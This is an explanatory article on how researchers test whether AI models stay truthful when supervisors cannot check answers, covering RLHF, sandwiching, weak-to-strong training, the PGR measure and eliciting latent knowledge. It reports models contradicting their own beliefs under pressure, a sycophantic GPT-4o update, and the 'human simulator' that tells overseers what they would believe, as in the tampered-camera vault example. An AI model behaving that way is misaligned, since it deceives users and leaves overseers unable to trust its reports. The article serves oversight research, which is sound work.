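# Testing whether AI models stay truthful on questions people cannot check

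## Why is truthfulness hard to check?

Chatbots like ChatGPT answer questions using large language models, which are AI systems that produce text. People ask them about subjects such as medicine, law and science, usually because they do not know the answer themselves. Developers correct these models largely by having people mark answers as good or bad, which works only as far as those people can tell the difference. AI safety researchers want to know what happens when people cannot. Nobody can mark answers to a question that no one understands, so the researchers use experiments that imitate this situation.

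A medical experiment by Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford shows how the problem arises in everyday use. They gave more than 1,200 people in Britain, most of them without medical training, a written description of an illness and asked them to work out with a chatbot what to do next. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), a public radio report, describes two users who were given the same scenario. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told that user to go straight to the emergency room. The other left out that phrase, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home. The condition was life-threatening, but a user who knew enough to recognise the second answer as bad advice probably would not have needed to ask.

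A panel of doctors had already agreed on the right course of action for each scenario. Participants chose it 43% of the time and named the right condition about a third of the time. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, another news report on the experiment, these results were no better than those of a control group who mostly used Google. Users were partly to blame because they did not know which symptoms to mention, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replied that it has since retired the model and that its newer ones do much better. Both points are fair, but a better model only makes bad answers rarer, and users still cannot recognize them.

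### Training on human ratings

In pretraining, the first stage of making a chatbot, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The model gets most of its knowledge and many of its errors from this stage, because a good predictor of human writing reproduces what people write whether or not it is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that would repeat the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

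Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

Next came the ratings. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. For a request $x$ where a contractor preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, this training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

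$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, used here as the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

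That formula uses the contractor's preference in place of truth. Suppose a contractor has to compare two answers about a drug interaction, one correct but hedged and clumsy, the other wrong but fluent and confident-sounding. If she cannot tell which is correct, she has to choose on some other basis, and the reward model learns to score answers on that basis. This can happen even when she is careful, if the question is beyond her expertise.

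Ratings are still useful where a rater can find out the answer, as when checking a summary against its source text. On tasks such as summarising, the InstructGPT models trained by Ouyang and colleagues made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

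User ratings can reward a model for something other than accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, which had probably amplified this behaviour. A small trial before the launch had gone well because the users in it liked the model. The episode is only suggestive, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and agreeing with people is a different fault from telling them falsehoods. Controlled experiments give more direct evidence that training on ratings can make a model more convincing without making it more correct.

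Models are also trained on more than ratings. OpenAI lists correctness among the things it rewards, along with helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Rewarding correctness helps when a person or program already has a correct answer to compare with the model's.

### Truthfulness and honesty

So far "truthful" has carried its everyday meaning, which runs two things together. Evans and colleagues pulled them apart, along with a third property that connects them:

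- A system is *truthful* if, for every statement S, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is *honest* if, for every statement S, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is *undeluded* if, for every statement S, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but neither honesty nor truthfulness guarantees the other. Evans illustrated this with the shape of the Earth in *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals from the same period. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. If the same system says the Earth is round because that answer scores better on science quizzes, it is truthful but not honest.

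These definitions are ideals. In practice, Evans and colleagues count a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. A system that never states anything meets both definitions, so any sensible test must also measure whether the answers are useful.

Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a public standard because one can judge it without deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. They also noted that training might satisfy a rule that demanded only honesty by giving the system convenient false beliefs, which it would then report sincerely. Experimenters have also favored truthfulness, for practical reasons. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be honest, but they measured truthfulness because they saw no way to determine the beliefs of what they called "a big black box".

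### What it means to say that a model knows

Honesty does need an account of belief, though, and so does any claim that a model knows more than it tells. Evans posed a puzzle about this in the same call for research: if GPT-3 can accurately predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to some question and a layperson "no", does it know that the correct answer is yes?

A model's success at predicting what a scientist would write doesn't show whether the model represents the scientist's answer as true. Arguably it does, since it links the right answer to the people most likely to be right, and a suitable prompt will bring that answer out. But to predict text, a model needs only a record of who tends to write what. It could store "scientists write yes" in the same way as "astrologers write that Mars governs aggression", with nothing to mark the first as a fact and the second as a custom. Similarly,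 an atheist may be able to say exactly what a Catholic would answer about purgatory without believing it.

Evans and colleagues offered two conditions for sensibly ascribing beliefs to a system. The beliefs should predict what the system does in situations where it acts competently, and they should correspond in a natural way to the computations that cause its behaviour. To test the first condition, we can watch what the model does when the answer matters and nobody has mentioned scientists. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave the simple example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. It will name Paris when asked directly, and it will also send a traveller to Paris if they ask the way to the capital.

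Ren and colleagues applied this idea by asking a model about a fact three times in a neutral way, adding two indirect questions when the answer was yes or no. They counted a consistent answer as the model's belief and recorded no belief if the answers conflicted. Then they put the same fact into a situation that gave the model a reason to misstate it, such as writing a press statement, and compared its answer there with its belief. Ten leading models of early 2025 contradicted their own neutral answers in about 27% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are dated, but the difference between the two correlations means that a rising accuracy score is not evidence of rising honesty.

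Even so, consistent answers are only weak evidence of belief, because a model that had learned to repeat the popular view every time would look just as settled in its opinions. Experimenters can also test a belief by changing the circumstances, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that new context easily changes what a model believes, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a part. An experimenter who sees a different answer may not be able to tell whether the model has changed its belief, is playing a role, or is being deceptive.

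The question of what a model "knows" was probably hardest to answer for GPT-3. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well, while early models often did not. The paper leaves open whether these are beliefs in a philosopher's sense, but it supports a modest working sense of "knows", in which the information is in the model and shapes what it does across many tasks, whichever character the prompt calls for.

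### Who could check the answer

How much any of this matters depends on who, if anyone, could find out whether an answer is true.

People could often check an answer, but doing so takes effort and time. Anyone can compare a summary with the document it summarises, or look up the American poverty rate for 2020, one of the facts Ren and colleagues used. But a rater with a hundred answers to check will skim, and the solution is to pay for more hours or supply better tools.

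Only an expert could check some other answers. In the headache case, the doctors could see that aspirin was the wrong advice, but the participant could not. Checking takes work even for experts. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terry Tao points out that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly, and that AI "has broken that signal" because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. A specialist who could once dismiss a poor proof at a glance now has to work through it.

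There are also answers that nobody could check. Evans and colleagues compared people facing a much more capable AI to a hunter-gatherer who is told that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The hunter-gatherer is no less intelligent than a palaeontologist, but has no fossils, no theory of evolution and no one to ask.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, far more than any person could read. People can still rely on it because the code is in Lean, a language whose checker tests every step against basic logical axioms, and the proof passed. A claim about what caused a war, or about what a new drug will do to people over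 thirty years, can't be broken down into steps that a small program can test.

The boundaries can change. Palaeontologists can now check the claim about birds, for example. Whether a question can be checked also depends on who is asking and what help they have, since a doctor may routinely check an answer that a patient cannot.

### Two responses

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge the work of systems more capable than they are, often with assistance from other AI systems. These methods try to improve the supervisor, the person or model whose judgments are used to train or question the system. An AI assistant might point out a flaw the supervisor would have missed, or two models might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Evans and colleagues described the general strategy as bootstrapping, in which humans use AI help to supervise an AI they could not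 supervise alone.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows about things its developers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it with an imaginary vault, where an AI guards a diamond by predicting what the security camera will show after each possible plan. People approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good, but some plans would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is gone. To predict that footage correctly, the model must in some sense have worked out that the tampering will happen, and the aim is for it to say so when asked. The authors' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, limits this aim to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers that the model knows. The obvious danger is a *human simulator*, a model that reports what its human evaluator would believe rather than what it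 knows itself.

Scalable oversight fails when no amount of help can get the supervisor to understand the point at issue. ELK does not need the supervisor to follow the model's reasoning, but it can only draw out what the model believes. It aims at what Evans and colleagues call honesty, and a model that honestly reports a mistaken belief still gives a false answer.

Researchers also need to check whether either has worked, but they have no correct answers to score against on questions that nobody can answer. Evans acknowledged this in his call for research, writing that researchers could not directly test whether models stay truthful when the topic shifts from things people understand well to things they do not, but could probably simulate it.

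## How is a question beyond human understanding simulated?

Evans made the suggestion in October 2021, in one part of a larger request for proposals from the funder Open Philanthropy, which abergal (2021) posted as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*. Evans proposed picking a question that some people can answer and having people who can't answer it supervise the model. To them, the question is as opaque as one that nobody understands. The experimenters know the answer but withhold it until the supervisors have finished, then check whether the model told the truth.

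Evans gave several examples of experiments that don't need a superhuman AI, only a model that has knowledge its supervisors lack. Researchers could train a translation model to answer questions honestly about German and Spanish, then ask it about French. They could train it on Spanish texts written for schoolchildren and test it on texts for university students. Or they could take a model that can both play Go and converse in English, train it to answer some kinds of question about the game, and test it on other kinds. Evans drew on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a 2021 post by Paul Christiano that proposed the translation version.

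### Building the experiment

Experimenters first choose a task that the supervisors are bad at but for which somebody can establish the correct answers, so that the results can be scored. Training for the task should also depend on human judgment. Go doesn't meet this condition, because a program can be trained to far outplay the people who built it using only the result of each game, without anyone judging its moves. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY tests whether readers have understood a short story of about 5,000 words.

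Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but test sets that are simpler than real questions can make a method look better than it is. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual sets often contain equal numbers of true and false statements, and only questions the model can answer definitely. They also tend to lack any feature that stands out to the model more than truth does. In a real collection of medical claims, popularity might stand out more than truth, and a method that seemed to find the truth might be picking up popularity.

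Next, the experimenters need evidence that the model has the knowledge. Suppose people who haven't read a story train a model to answer questions about it, and it gives false answers. If the model couldn't follow the story, these are ordinary mistakes, and the experimenters learn nothing from them about their supervision. Experimenters usually check this by giving a copy of the model some correct answers, either as training or as examples in the prompt, and seeing how well it then does. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a small or moderate amount of such help gets it to perform well, since that suggests it already had most of the knowledge. They count a capable model as misaligned if it does badly when someone simply asks it to do the task.

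The copy's score serves as the *ceiling*, an estimate of the best the model could do with what it knows. The estimate depends on the training method. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on correct answers to a range of language tasks in two ways. Fine-tuning the whole model gave an average accuracy of 82%. Training only a probe, a small classifier that reads the unchanged model's internal activations, gave 72%. Some of the difference may be knowledge that the probe could not reach, but fine-tuning can also teach a model things it did not know, so the ceiling can overstate what the model knew beforehand.

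The experimenters then restrict what the supervisors know. They have to check that this works, because people sometimes know things nobody expected them to, and an AI supervisor's training data may have covered the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) checked by asking every judge for an answer before showing them any arguments. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The human judges in the main debate experiment initially picked the true one of two statements 41% of the time. GPT-5.2 initially picked it 85% of the time when the researchers had not given it a mistaken belief. A reader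 who saw only the final scores could easily mistake what GPT-5.2 already knew for an effect of the debate.

The supervisors can then train the model by labelling or rating answers, after which the experimenters test it alone. Alternatively, they can leave the model unchanged, question it, and give final answers of their own. Bowman and colleagues chose questioning because it is simpler. Their participants chatted with an assistant and tried to reach answers they could justifiably trust. A good result with this method shows that people can get true answers out of an unreliable model, but not that the model would tell the truth to someone who questioned it less carefully.

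Researchers must hide the correct answers from the supervisors and avoid using them in many of their own small decisions, such as when to stop training. Burns and colleagues found that a large model trained on a much weaker supervisor's labels often improved at first, then got worse as it picked up the supervisor's mistakes. On language tasks, using the correct answers to stop training at the best point recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, compared with training to the end. The researchers called this cheating, because nobody could do it on a question whose answer was really unknown. They had also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, so they set aside their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks for a fresh test. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) describes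 a similar precaution, in which the experimenters discarded the questions' answer keys or answer-checking rules except when calculating accuracy.

At the end, experts score the result or researchers check it against an answer key. If the score is poor, the researchers revise their method and try again. Bowman and colleagues call this the outer loop. It follows an inner loop, in which the non-experts work until they are convinced that the model performs well. Each pass through the outer loop lets a little information about the correct answers influence the method. A question beyond everyone's understanding would have no outer loop, so the aim is a method that works in the inner loop at the first attempt.

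### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who later helped pose the problem of the diamond in the vault, proposed a version of this design in March 2021. Her first example was GPT-3 giving health advice. The model had learned a great deal about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to answer questions as one of those strangers would. She wanted to know how people who understood less about illness than the model did could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had got it.

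She proposed "sandwiching" the model between people who are worse than it at some task and people who are better. Researchers would look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. In her coding example, expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions that solve puzzles. The researchers then try to get the same performance from a process that people who can't program could carry out. In the science example, specialists in economics or physics train a model to give long answers to questions in their field, and people who know very little about the field try to match the result. For translation between English and French, the experts speak both languages fluently, while the other group speaks only one and perhaps has a dictionary for the other.

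The less capable group can have plenty of help, as long as that help would still exist if there were no experts. Cotra suggested training other models to explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, and splitting a problem among many people. Bowman and colleagues, who ran an early test of the design, set a stricter rule that bars the non-experts from using anything from the experts, including material that experts have already written. In a medical experiment, they could not consult a doctor or a textbook. They might instead ask the model the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that it gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence, although a model can be consistently wrong. Cotra's explanations of terms and summaries of papers would arguably break this rule. Experimenters have to decide how much expert writing to allow, because a good textbook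 would make the non-experts much less ignorant of the subject.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) finds an early version of the idea in a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell. Researchers still use it, as in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), where the non-expert is a user who wants some software but can't fully specify it or check the finished product. The model writes a document describing what the software should do, and an expert evaluates the document.

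A later set of criteria helps researchers identify sandwiching projects that are likely to be informative. A project needs a trustworthy measure of success, a model that can outperform its supervisors, and a simple plan with a reasonable chance of working. It also needs "headroom", meaning that ordinary methods, such as training on the supervisors' ratings, leave plenty of room for improvement. These methods should fall short because the ratings reward the wrong thing, not merely because the model is too weak. The clearest sign of this would be that a larger model trained the same way did no better.

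One project that only partly meets the criteria would ask questions about a long document while showing each supervisor a snippet of about 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). It gets five out of five for measurement, because other people can read the whole document and judge the answers. It gets three for the model's advantage, which exists only because of the artificial limit, and two for headroom, because a larger model would probably do better under any kind of training. It gets four for its plan, in which one model could find the passage most likely to support an answer and the supervisor could judge that passage.

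### Making the knowledge gap

The choice of restriction matters so much because it decides what sort of ignorance the experiment imitates.

Using novices comes closest to reproducing ignorance as it occurs in everyday life. Someone who has never studied physics lacks the concepts as well as the facts, so giving them one missing sentence wouldn't be enough for them to understand. But novices differ in what they know and have mistaken beliefs of their own, so experimenters have to measure the knowledge gap rather than set it. Experimenters also can't remove experts' influence on the model, which learned much of its physics from text that physicists wrote. No such text exists for a question that nobody has answered.

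Experimenters who want to know exactly what a supervisor is missing can hide a document from the supervisor. The model reads the document, the supervisor sees only what the model writes or quotes, and people who have read everything supply the correct answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows that hiding the document handicaps even strong supervisors. AI judges assessed whether statements agreed with a source document, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. They scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. In another test, a leading model that could not see the source did worse than a mid-range model that could.

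Withholding a document from the supervisor creates a clean gap in access, but the supervisor would understand the document if given it, unlike a layperson given a proof in algebraic geometry. Partly for this reason, Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics and a more capable model as debater. They wanted a broad difference in ability, including skill at persuasion, though this is much harder to measure than a missing document.

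A time limit has a similar effect without hiding anything. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer a question about a QuALITY story that would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Experimenters can adjust this gap by changing the time limit, and the same person could often supply the correct answer if given longer. Experimenters do need questions that a quick search won't settle. In earlier work with these stories, people who had 45 seconds and a strong incentive to be right still did badly, which suggests that one or two keyword searches are not enough. A time limit imitates the case of the rater with a hundred answers to check much better than that of the hunter-gatherer and the dinosaurs, where extra time would not have helped.

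Supervisors who don't know a language cannot understand a text in it, however long they study it. Experimenters can also give them part of the missing knowledge and withhold the rest. In Christiano's translation experiment, supervisors might have a dictionary and a grammar book but no way to judge whether a French sentence sounds angry or sad. Bilingual speakers know the correct answers. The weakness, which Christiano acknowledged, is that honest explanations of French sentences resemble text in the model's pretraining data. The model may be copying a familiar kind of text, which would not help with knowledge that no human has written about.

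Another approach is to have supervisors label only what they can label correctly. They answer easy questions, and the experimenters test the model on hard ones, hoping that it generalises from easy to hard. Since the training labels contain no errors, a failure on the hard questions must come from the jump in difficulty or from the model's own limits. This approach does not simulate a supervisor who marks false answers as true, as the contractor with the drug question might.

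Difficulty is also hard to define. For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues used ratings based on how often human players solve them. They trained models on puzzles rated below various cut-offs between 800 and 1300 and counted those above 2000 as hard. Most language tasks have no such ratings, so the researchers tried two substitutes. They looked for the smallest model that reliably got a question right, and they asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the extra context sometimes made them easier for small models. The experiment is a weaker test than it appears if the questions are hard for people but easy for the model, which may happen.

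The easiest way to create a gap in ability is to replace the human supervisors with a weaker model. Experimenters don't have to recruit anyone, they can repeat a trial in hours, and they can widen or narrow the gap by picking models of different sizes. The largest model that Burns and colleagues used took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a model with 135 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) supervised models with 8 billion.

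A small model used in place of a human judge may make different mistakes than a person would. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but gave weaker models no comparable benefit in most settings. Another problem is that if the stronger model is more accurate and answers honestly, the weaker one does best by accepting every answer, and an experiment in which it does so doesn't test its ability to supervise. Designers often avoid this by giving the stronger model an incentive to mislead, for example by telling it to argue for a false answer.

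### Measuring how much the model recovers

Suppose a model answers 66% of the hidden questions correctly after training. That would be a good result if its supervisors knew almost nothing, and a poor one if they got 65% and the model could have managed 95%. Burns and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which places the model between its supervisor and its ceiling:

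$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained score} - \text{supervisor score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor score}}$$

The researchers obtained the three scores from three models. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to half of the questions in a dataset and had it label the other half. Then they trained a large model on those labels. To get the ceiling score, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same procedure and formula. When people are the supervisors, their score replaces the small model's.

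A PGR of 0 means the trained model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling. The value is negative if the model did worse than the supervisor. When the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is narrow, a few lucky answers can raise PGR a lot. On a 100-question test with a supervisor at 60 and a ceiling at 90, one more correct answer adds about 0.03. If the supervisor had scored 85, the same answer would add 0.2.

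An invented example shows a more serious limitation of PGR. Novices answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 60 right. The ceiling is 90. Two models, A and B, train on the novices' answers to other questions and then answer the same 100.

| | Right where novices were right (of 60) | Right where novices were wrong (of 40) | Total right | PGR | Same answer as novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58 | 8 | 66 | 0.2 | 90 |
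| Model B | 42 | 24 | 66 | 0.2 | 58 |

Both models score 66, so both have a PGR of (66 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.2. They differ in how often they agree with the novices, as the last column shows. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so Model A agrees with the novices on the 58 questions that both got right and the 32 that both got wrong, for a total of 90. Model B agrees with them on 42 that both got right and 16 that both got wrong, for a total of 58.

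The ceiling shows how much knowledge each model failed to report. The novices answered 60 questions correctly, so a model that gets 90 right must get at least 30 of the 40 they missed. Model A got only 8 of those 40 right. So on at least 22 questions, it gave the novices' wrong answer although the same model gave the right one when trained on correct answers. For model B, the minimum is 6. Model A looks much more like a human simulator, a difference that a PGR of 0.2 does not show.

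Model B got 18 questions wrong that the novices got right, and anyone using it for everyday questions would find it irritating. But the novices could catch those 18 errors, while they would have approved 32 of model A's 34 errors. If the novices rated both models' answers, they would prefer model A by a wide margin, and training on their ratings would reinforce its mistakes. An overall score therefore can't show whether a model stays truthful on questions beyond its supervisors' understanding. Experimenters have to separately examine the questions that the supervisors got wrong.

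Experiments also show that the average accuracy of labels is not enough to predict what a model learns from them. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes, such as random errors or errors only on the longest questions, and the large models' results varied widely from one set to another. A model can often ignore random errors because they have no pattern to learn, but it can easily learn to answer long questions wrongly. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a related result for simple linear learners. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations. The student's error is 3 when it cannot represent the supervisors' largest mistakes, and 6 when it can represent and so copy them.

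What the student already knows also matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and end up at 75%. This is possible if the two get different questions right, because the student can then add the teacher's knowledge to its own. The experimenters therefore measured how similar the student and teacher were before training, as well as how accurate each was.

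To study the supervisor's errors separately, experimenters need the supervisor's answers to the test questions as well as the training questions. Burns and colleagues saved these answers and reported how often student and supervisor agreed when the supervisor was right and when it was wrong. A shared mistake does not prove imitation, because novices and model may both have picked up the same popular misconception, the novices from conversation and the model from pretraining. It helps to test the model on the same questions before the supervisors train it, because any mistake it already makes can't have come from that training. Questions with more than two options also help, because if there are four wrong answers and the model repeatedly chooses the same one as the novices, the match is unlikely to be chance.

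## Why might correct feedback still not produce honesty?

People can keep mistaken labels out of training by labeling only the questions they are sure about. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the resulting model might still give false answers to questions people can't check, even when it has the information to answer them correctly. Their argument depends on how the AI in their imaginary vault works.

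### The predictor and the reporter

The vault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond from burglars. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI is built around a *predictor*, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, then outputs the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted video, which would look just as good if a burglar had swapped the diamond for a convincing fake.

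Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but they didn't want safety to depend on an arms race between the owner's sensors and the owner's own AI. They wanted to ask the AI what was going on, so they added a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

Developers have to train the reporter, but they have reliable answers only for situations that people understand. They could start by putting a weak AI in charge of the vault, one so clumsy at tampering that anyone watching would notice. People would label these cases correctly, and the developers would hope that the reporter would still answer correctly when a stronger AI took over.

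At least two kinds of reporter would answer every one of these training questions correctly. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault or inside a burglar's bag. A *human simulator* ignores what the predictor has inferred and answers with what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video.

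| What happens | What a person would conclude | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A burglar takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
| A burglar takes it after clumsily covering the lens with a photograph | It is gone | No | No | Yes |
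| A burglar takes it after feeding the camera a perfect fake image | It is there | No | Yes | No |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its average error, or loss. For $n$ training cases, where $R(x_i)$ is the reporter's answer to case $x_i$, $y_i$ is the label and $\ell$ measures how far apart they are, the loss is

$$L(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(R(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The two reporters give the same answer in every training case, so their losses are equal. More cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because each would add the same amount to both reporters' total loss. Adding cases like the last row would make matters worse, because people would label them "yes" and training would penalize the direct translator for answering correctly.

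### Two attempts to tell them apart

Christiano and colleagues looked for solutions by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a plausible situation in which the method would still produce a human simulator. One such situation is enough to defeat a method, because the researchers wanted one that would work however capable the model became and however it thought. A counterexample therefore shows that a method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

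One proposal was to get the labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the result. Because the operator planned the tampering, the labels are correct even where an observer would have been fooled, so a reporter that simulates an observer gets some labels wrong.

The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better observer. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover, and the operator exploits one that an ordinary observer would not think to check. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred would match every label the operator gives, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach the operator some of that physics, and the builder could then use harder cases. But training might give the predictor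 new knowledge more easily than any assistant could explain it to people, and then some attacks would always remain.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for new proposals, and its *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among the 197 entries. Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that used the reporter's behaviour across similar cases. For example, a burglar might raise a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of video. Hardly anything in the vault changes between attempts, and a direct translator reports a theft each time. A human simulator reports a theft until the screen becomes too fast to see, then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. Developers might therefore penalise any reporter whose answers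 change abruptly when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

This works only if small changes in the predictor's internal state correspond to small changes in the world, and they might not. A predictor could store its knowledge as a list of sentences, in which case adding the word "not" to one of them would barely change its internal state but would reverse a fact. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too, perhaps more than the human simulator's.

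The centre gave 32 prizes to proposals that it thought survived the counterexamples it had already published, and described new counterexamples to the winning ideas. This record is discouraging, but a method that fails in a specially constructed situation may still work on the models people build. Christiano had put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### From the vault to a theorem

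*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) restated the problem mathematically. In one example, a model learns to predict whether pieces of computer code are correct, using labels from a human engineer that are all right. The model then has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. It might have learned to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies are perfect in training, but they give opposite answers about the subtly faulty code.

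To prove anything about this, the researchers needed an exact definition of honesty. They represent the world as a network of variables, with arrows showing which ones influence which, and the model's beliefs as a second network that may differ from the first. Let $Y$ be the variable that a question asks about, such as whether the code works, and let $o$ be everything the model observes. The answer $y$ is honest if

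$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}$$

where $\Pr_A$ stands for probabilities according to the model's own beliefs. An honest model, in other words, gives the answer it considers most probable. This is more permissive than the everyday idea. Suppose a program has crashed and a model gives three possible causes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. It counts as honest if it flatly states the first, although it thinks that answer is more likely wrong than right. Friedl and colleagues considered asking for probabilities instead, but chose best guesses partly because chatbots mostly make plain assertions.

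An honest answer can still be false because the speaker lacks the information to do better, or because they have the information but misunderstand the world. The researchers illustrate both cases with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. Another has linesmen who are never wrong, but he overrules a correct call because he mistakenly believes somebody has bribed them.

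If neither problem arises, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove this under two conditions. The model's observations must settle the answer, so that anyone with an accurate picture of the world would give the true answer a probability of 1. The model must also be highly capable, meaning that it makes nearly the best possible decisions even when its environment changes in many different ways. An earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that such a model must have learned a nearly accurate picture of cause and effect. If its performance falls short of the best possible by at most $\delta$, then for some constant $C$

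$$\Pr\nolimits_A(\text{true answer} \mid o) \;\ge\; 1 - C\delta$$

If $C\delta$ is less than one half, the model must assign the true answer a higher probability than all the others combined, so its honest answer is the true one. The condition on observations is demanding, but it's reasonable for code, because a program's text and a statement of what it should do usually settle whether it works. Nothing a model can observe today settles what a new drug will do to people over thirty years, so the theorem doesn't apply to that question.

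Rewarding a model for true answers favors honesty. Similarly, a referee who earns a bonus whenever an infallible video review agrees with him does best by calling what he thinks most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong. But in the code example, the reward comes from an engineer, and the model earns it by agreeing with the engineer.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

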